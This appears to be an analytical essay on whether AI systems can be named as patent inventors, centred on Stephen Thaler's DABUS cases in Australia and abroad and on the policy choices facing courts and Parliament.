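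Most applicants now face the practical question of who counts as the inventor when people use AI in their work. FB Rice, a firm of Australian patent attorneys, argues in its guide *Inventing with AI* that the system's operators will typically qualify, because they usually contribute materially to the invention by setting the system's objectives, supplying its data and making decisions based on its output. The firm advises operators to keep records of how they used the AI. Mitchell, Lokan and colleagues (2025), in *Imminent implications of Gen-AI on Australian patent law & practice*, treat the rule that an inventor must be human as settled and put disputes over inventorship first among the likely effects of generative AI.

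The rule is also hard to enforce. A packaging company that got a new container from an AI system would have good reason to name one of its engineers as the inventor, and the Commissioner would seldom know whether the engineer had contributed anything. IPwars expected the truth to come out only if someone opposed the patent or challenged it in court, and probably only if a disgruntled former employee spoke up. The company would still risk revocation.

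### DABUS in other countries

South Africa granted Thaler a patent naming DABUS as the inventor in July 2021, a few days before Justice Beach's ruling. The Global Legal Post's *Australian court agrees with South Africa that AI can be inventors* presents the two events as agreement between the countries, which overstates the significance of the South African grant. The South African office did not examine patent applications for novelty or inventive step, and the grant did not follow a court ruling on whether a machine can invent.

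The UK Supreme Court ruled against Thaler in December 2023 (IPwars, *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS*). Lord Kitchin, with whom the other judges agreed, wrote that DABUS was "not a person, let alone a natural person", and that it had not devised any relevant invention. The result matches Australia's, but the British statute is worded differently. It provides that a patent may be granted "primarily to the inventor" and then covers other claimants. Allsop and colleagues had stressed such differences in 2022, when they relied on the Australian text to reach the same outcome as the English Court of Appeal. Singh, Sareen and Joshi (2026) reported in *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* that the United States, the European Union and India also require inventors to be natural persons.

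In June 2025, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court refused to accept DABUS as the inventor but let the application proceed with Thaler named instead. Justice Edelman had suggested a similar route. To follow it in Australia, Thaler would have to show that he had materially contributed to the inventive concept of the container or the beacon, even though he had told the Australian courts that he was not the inventor.

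## Rimmer's commentary and the debate over AI inventors

No statement by Rimmer on DABUS is readily traceable, so his view of the Australian rulings is unknown. His Bepress profile does not mention the case, and neither does the list of his posts on Infojustice or QUT's posts about his work, which are mostly about tobacco control, technology transfer and access to medicines. He may have commented on it elsewhere.

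Rimmer's closest work to this debate is *Reinventing the Wheel*, a chapter on the rise and abolition of Australia's innovation patent, which was cheaper and shorter than the standard patent and had a lower threshold. The chapter has useful evidence on patent incentives and on how Australia changes its patent law, but it does not discuss AI inventors or indicate what he thinks about Thaler's case. Other commentators have argued about the case at length.

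### Did DABUS invent anything by itself?

The Artificial Inventor Project claims that DABUS would have been the sole inventor, at least under American and British law, if it had been a natural person. Thaler, who developed, used and owned the system, has consistently held this position. He also stated on his British forms that he was not the inventor, as the High Court of Justice's *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025) records.

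The evidence for the claim comes largely from Thaler. Weber's profile for The Economist, *The inventor who fell in love with his AI*, describes him at 73, visiting DABUS every weekday in an office in St Louis. He believed it could bring about a new age of machine consciousness and creativity. In Patentology's *Profile of the Creator of AI ‘Inventor’ DABUS Raises More Questions* (2023), Summerfield could not tell whether the profile's portrait of an isolated and seemingly obsessed man was accurate, but thought it raised further questions about the test cases if it was. Thaler's devotion to DABUS is a reason to want somebody else to check the machine's records, though it does not make his account false. In Australia, the agreed facts made that check unnecessary.

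Suppose, as in the project's hypothetical, that DABUS had been a junior designer whom Thaler had trained. A teacher does not become the inventor of whatever a student later devises, so teaching the system words and images might not make Thaler an inventor. The content of its output would matter much more. DABUS stored chains of linked concepts, which another network could put into words. If a chain already described a container wall with matching pits and bulges, Thaler may have done little more than recognise a good idea. But if it merely linked a bottle, a fractal and a better grip, and Thaler worked out how the containers would lock together, he contributed to the inventive concept and was at least a joint inventor.

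In *Artificial Intelligence Systems as Inventors?*, a position statement from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, Kim, Drexl and colleagues (2021) thought Justice Beach's ruling appeared ground-breaking only at first sight. Their caution was justified, since nobody had shown that DABUS was in fact an inventor.

Summerfield's broader doubt that any machine could yet invent is now out of date. AI systems can design new proteins, some of which bind to their intended targets in laboratory tests. Researchers may use several models, some to propose designs and others to choose which to test.

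It is hard to say how much of the inventing people still do in such a project. Somebody presumably decides that the targets are worth pursuing and arranges the tests. But asking for a protein that binds to a given target only states the problem, and a test may only confirm that the machine's solution works. FB Rice argues that operators usually qualify as inventors, partly because they make decisions based on the output. That argument is weaker when other models help make those decisions.

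A person might still contribute by finding a use for one of the proteins, since binding to a target does not make a protein a medicine. The treatment could then have a human inventor even if the protein did not. None of this helps Thaler much, because what AI systems can do now is not evidence of what DABUS did before the first filings in 2018.

### Naming the machine

Abbott's case for recognizing AI inventors is mainly about honesty. He wants to stop people from taking credit for a machine's inventions, so the objection that a machine cannot enjoy the credit does not answer his argument.

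A better answer is that the law could get the same honesty by changing the application form, which could ask what part an AI system played and let the applicant leave the inventor's name blank. The public would learn how the invention came about, and nobody would have to decide whether a machine can be an inventor.

Abbott may care less about naming DABUS as the inventor than the publicity suggested. According to GJE, he argues that the more important legal issue was always whether intellectual property rights could cover AI-generated output at all. A legislature could allow patents on such output without recognising machine inventors, by giving the patent to a person responsible for the system. Britain's 1988 copyright statute took roughly this approach to computer-generated works, treating the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. Australia's Patents Act has no equivalent.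 Thaler said he was not the inventor, so he needed the courts to accept DABUS as the inventor before he could raise the larger issue.

Some scholars defended parts of the first ruling even after the Full Court reversed it. Yuvaraj and Kariyawasam concluded in *The Inventive Step Requirement and Artificial Intelligence in Australian Patent Law* (2022) that the inventive step requirement does not prevent an applicant from naming a non-human inventor. That seems right, for the reason Justice Beach had given, but Thaler lost because he had no human inventor from whom to trace his right to a patent.

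Blaszczyk (2024), in *Impossibility of Artificial Inventors*, argued against machine inventors on both doctrinal and theoretical grounds. "Impossibility" fairly describes the position under the present Australian Act, as the Full Court read it, but it would be too strong for patent law in general, since Parliament can define "inventor" as it likes.

### Incentives, ownership and the standard for human inventors

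Rita Matulionyte of Macquarie Law School was among the early advocates of reform. A month after the Australian patent office's decision, and before any Australian court had ruled, Maguire (2021) reported her view in *Machines can't invent, says the law, but at what cost to progress?* that the refusals of Thaler's applications showed a need to change the law. Alexandra George and Toby Walsh of UNSW Sydney later argued in *Nature* that patent law was inadequate for inventions that AI makes and humans could not. Technology Decisions' *If AI invents something, who gets the patent?* summarises their argument.

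The incentive argument is strongest for medicines. A model might design a protein in minutes, but a company may have to test it for years before selling a treatment, and may not do that testing if competitors can copy the result. The company could try to patent a later step that had a human inventor, such as a new way of using the protein. That patent would often protect less than one on the molecule itself, so a useful treatment might go undeveloped.

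The argument is much weaker for Thaler's food container, which should need far less testing. IP Australia's *Generative AI and the IP rights system* says that generative AI can produce novel content quickly, in large volumes and at little cost, and that this raises big questions for the intellectual property system. A standard patent can last 20 years, however little the invention cost. A packaging company that can generate a hundred container designs in an afternoon may not need such long exclusive rights as an incentive to do so. There is little evidence on how many AI-generated inventions would depend on patents, and it seems reasonable to expect those who want the new rights to supply it.

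The innovation patent is a reason not to assume that the incentive will work. Australia introduced it in 2001 to help small and medium-sized businesses. Each patent lasted up to eight years, and the patent office granted it without first checking whether the invention met the legal standard. To expose this lack of examination, the patent attorney John Keogh obtained one that same year for the wheel, which he called a "circular transportation facilitation device".

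Rimmer's chapter sets out later research on the innovation patent system. IP Australia's economists reported in 2015 that 74% of the small businesses and private inventors who used the system filed once and never again, and that 83% never received an enforceable right. The Productivity Commission, which advises the federal government on economic policy, argued in 2016 that low-value patents made it harder for innovative firms to know whether they were infringing others' rights. Rimmer calls the episode a cautionary tale for countries considering a second-tier patent. He does not extend the lesson to AI, and the comparison is limited because an AI-generated invention would still have to pass full examination for a standard patent. But Parliament had expected the innovation patent to encourage small firms to innovate, and the later data showed little sign that it did.

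Abbott's rule, which by default gives the patent to the owner of the AI system, would suit Thaler better than a small biotechnology company that rents a model from a large AI developer. The developer would own the company's discoveries unless the two agreed otherwise. Competition might push AI developers to leave patents with their customers, but a small customer would have little power to negotiate. Giving the patent to the user would avoid much of this problem, so the danger of concentration is a better argument against Abbott's ownership rule than against all patents on AI-generated inventions. Some of the danger would remain even if users owned the patents, because a large company could use its computing power to claim many more designs than a small one.

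Human inventors might also face the higher standard that Justice Beach thought possible. If skilled protein designers ordinarily use AI models, someone working without one would find it harder to get a patent. This would happen because the tools had become common, whether or not the law recognised machines as inventors, so refusing patents on AI-generated inventions would not prevent it. If companies published the designs they could not patent, those designs would count as existing knowledge and make patents even harder for later applicants to get.

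### Courts or Parliament

The case for letting courts adapt the word "inventor" is that Parliament left it undefined and courts have long applied other old patent terms to new technology. Rimmer's chapter includes a 2022 case in which three High Court judges wanted to do the same. The court split three to three over whether a patent could cover Aristocrat's electronic gaming machine. Justices Gordon, Edelman and Steward would have allowed it because they thought a law meant to encourage innovation should not reach a different result when software and digital images replaced cogs and reels. The other three judges saw only a new game on a conventional computer.

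Gordon and Edelman were also on the panel that refused Thaler special leave later that year. Their position in *Aristocrat* makes it unlikely that they refused because they disliked applying patent law to new machines. In *Aristocrat*, the judges could read in the patent documents what the gaming machine did. Thaler's case depended on how people and a machine had arrived at an invention, and the court could not examine that because the facts were agreed.

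*Aristocrat* also shows a risk of relying on judges. The appeal failed because the court was tied, and Rimmer says the legal profession was worried about the lack of clarity over what patents could cover. He saw strong philosophical differences among the judges. A High Court ruling on AI inventors could be just as divided.

Matulionyte, George and Walsh all looked to law reform. Thaler's allies have not relied on courts alone either. Abbott (2023) gave evidence to a US Senate subcommittee at a hearing on AI, patents, innovation and competition. Legislators could allow patents on AI-generated inventions and also decide who should own them, shorten their term or raise the standard for inventive step. Justice Beach could only accept or reject the application in front of him, and a rule that suited Thaler might work badly for everyone who rents an AI system.

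The best reply is that Parliament may do nothing. A specialist body, the Advisory Council on Intellectual Property, once advised on such reforms, but the government dissolved it after its 2015 report on the innovation patent. Rimmer notes that IP Australia has since had to do more policy work itself, and that parliamentary committees have often questioned whether they are well placed to handle the technicalities. He doubts that abolishing the council made reform more efficient.

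On AI inventorship, IP Australia would probably be advising on a rule that its own Commissioner had defended in court. It would not necessarily oppose a change, since it had said that the appeal did not represent a government position. But people would more readily trust an independent review to be impartial from the start.

Reform can also be slow even when the evidence is fairly clear. The advisory council called for an end to the innovation patent in May 2015, and the Productivity Commission agreed the following year, but applicants could file new ones until August 2021. A change to the rules on inventors would probably be more contentious. Meanwhile, without redefining "inventor", a court could decide the narrower question of how little a person can contribute to an AI system's result and still be its inventor. The court would need a case with evidence of what the person and the system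 each did.
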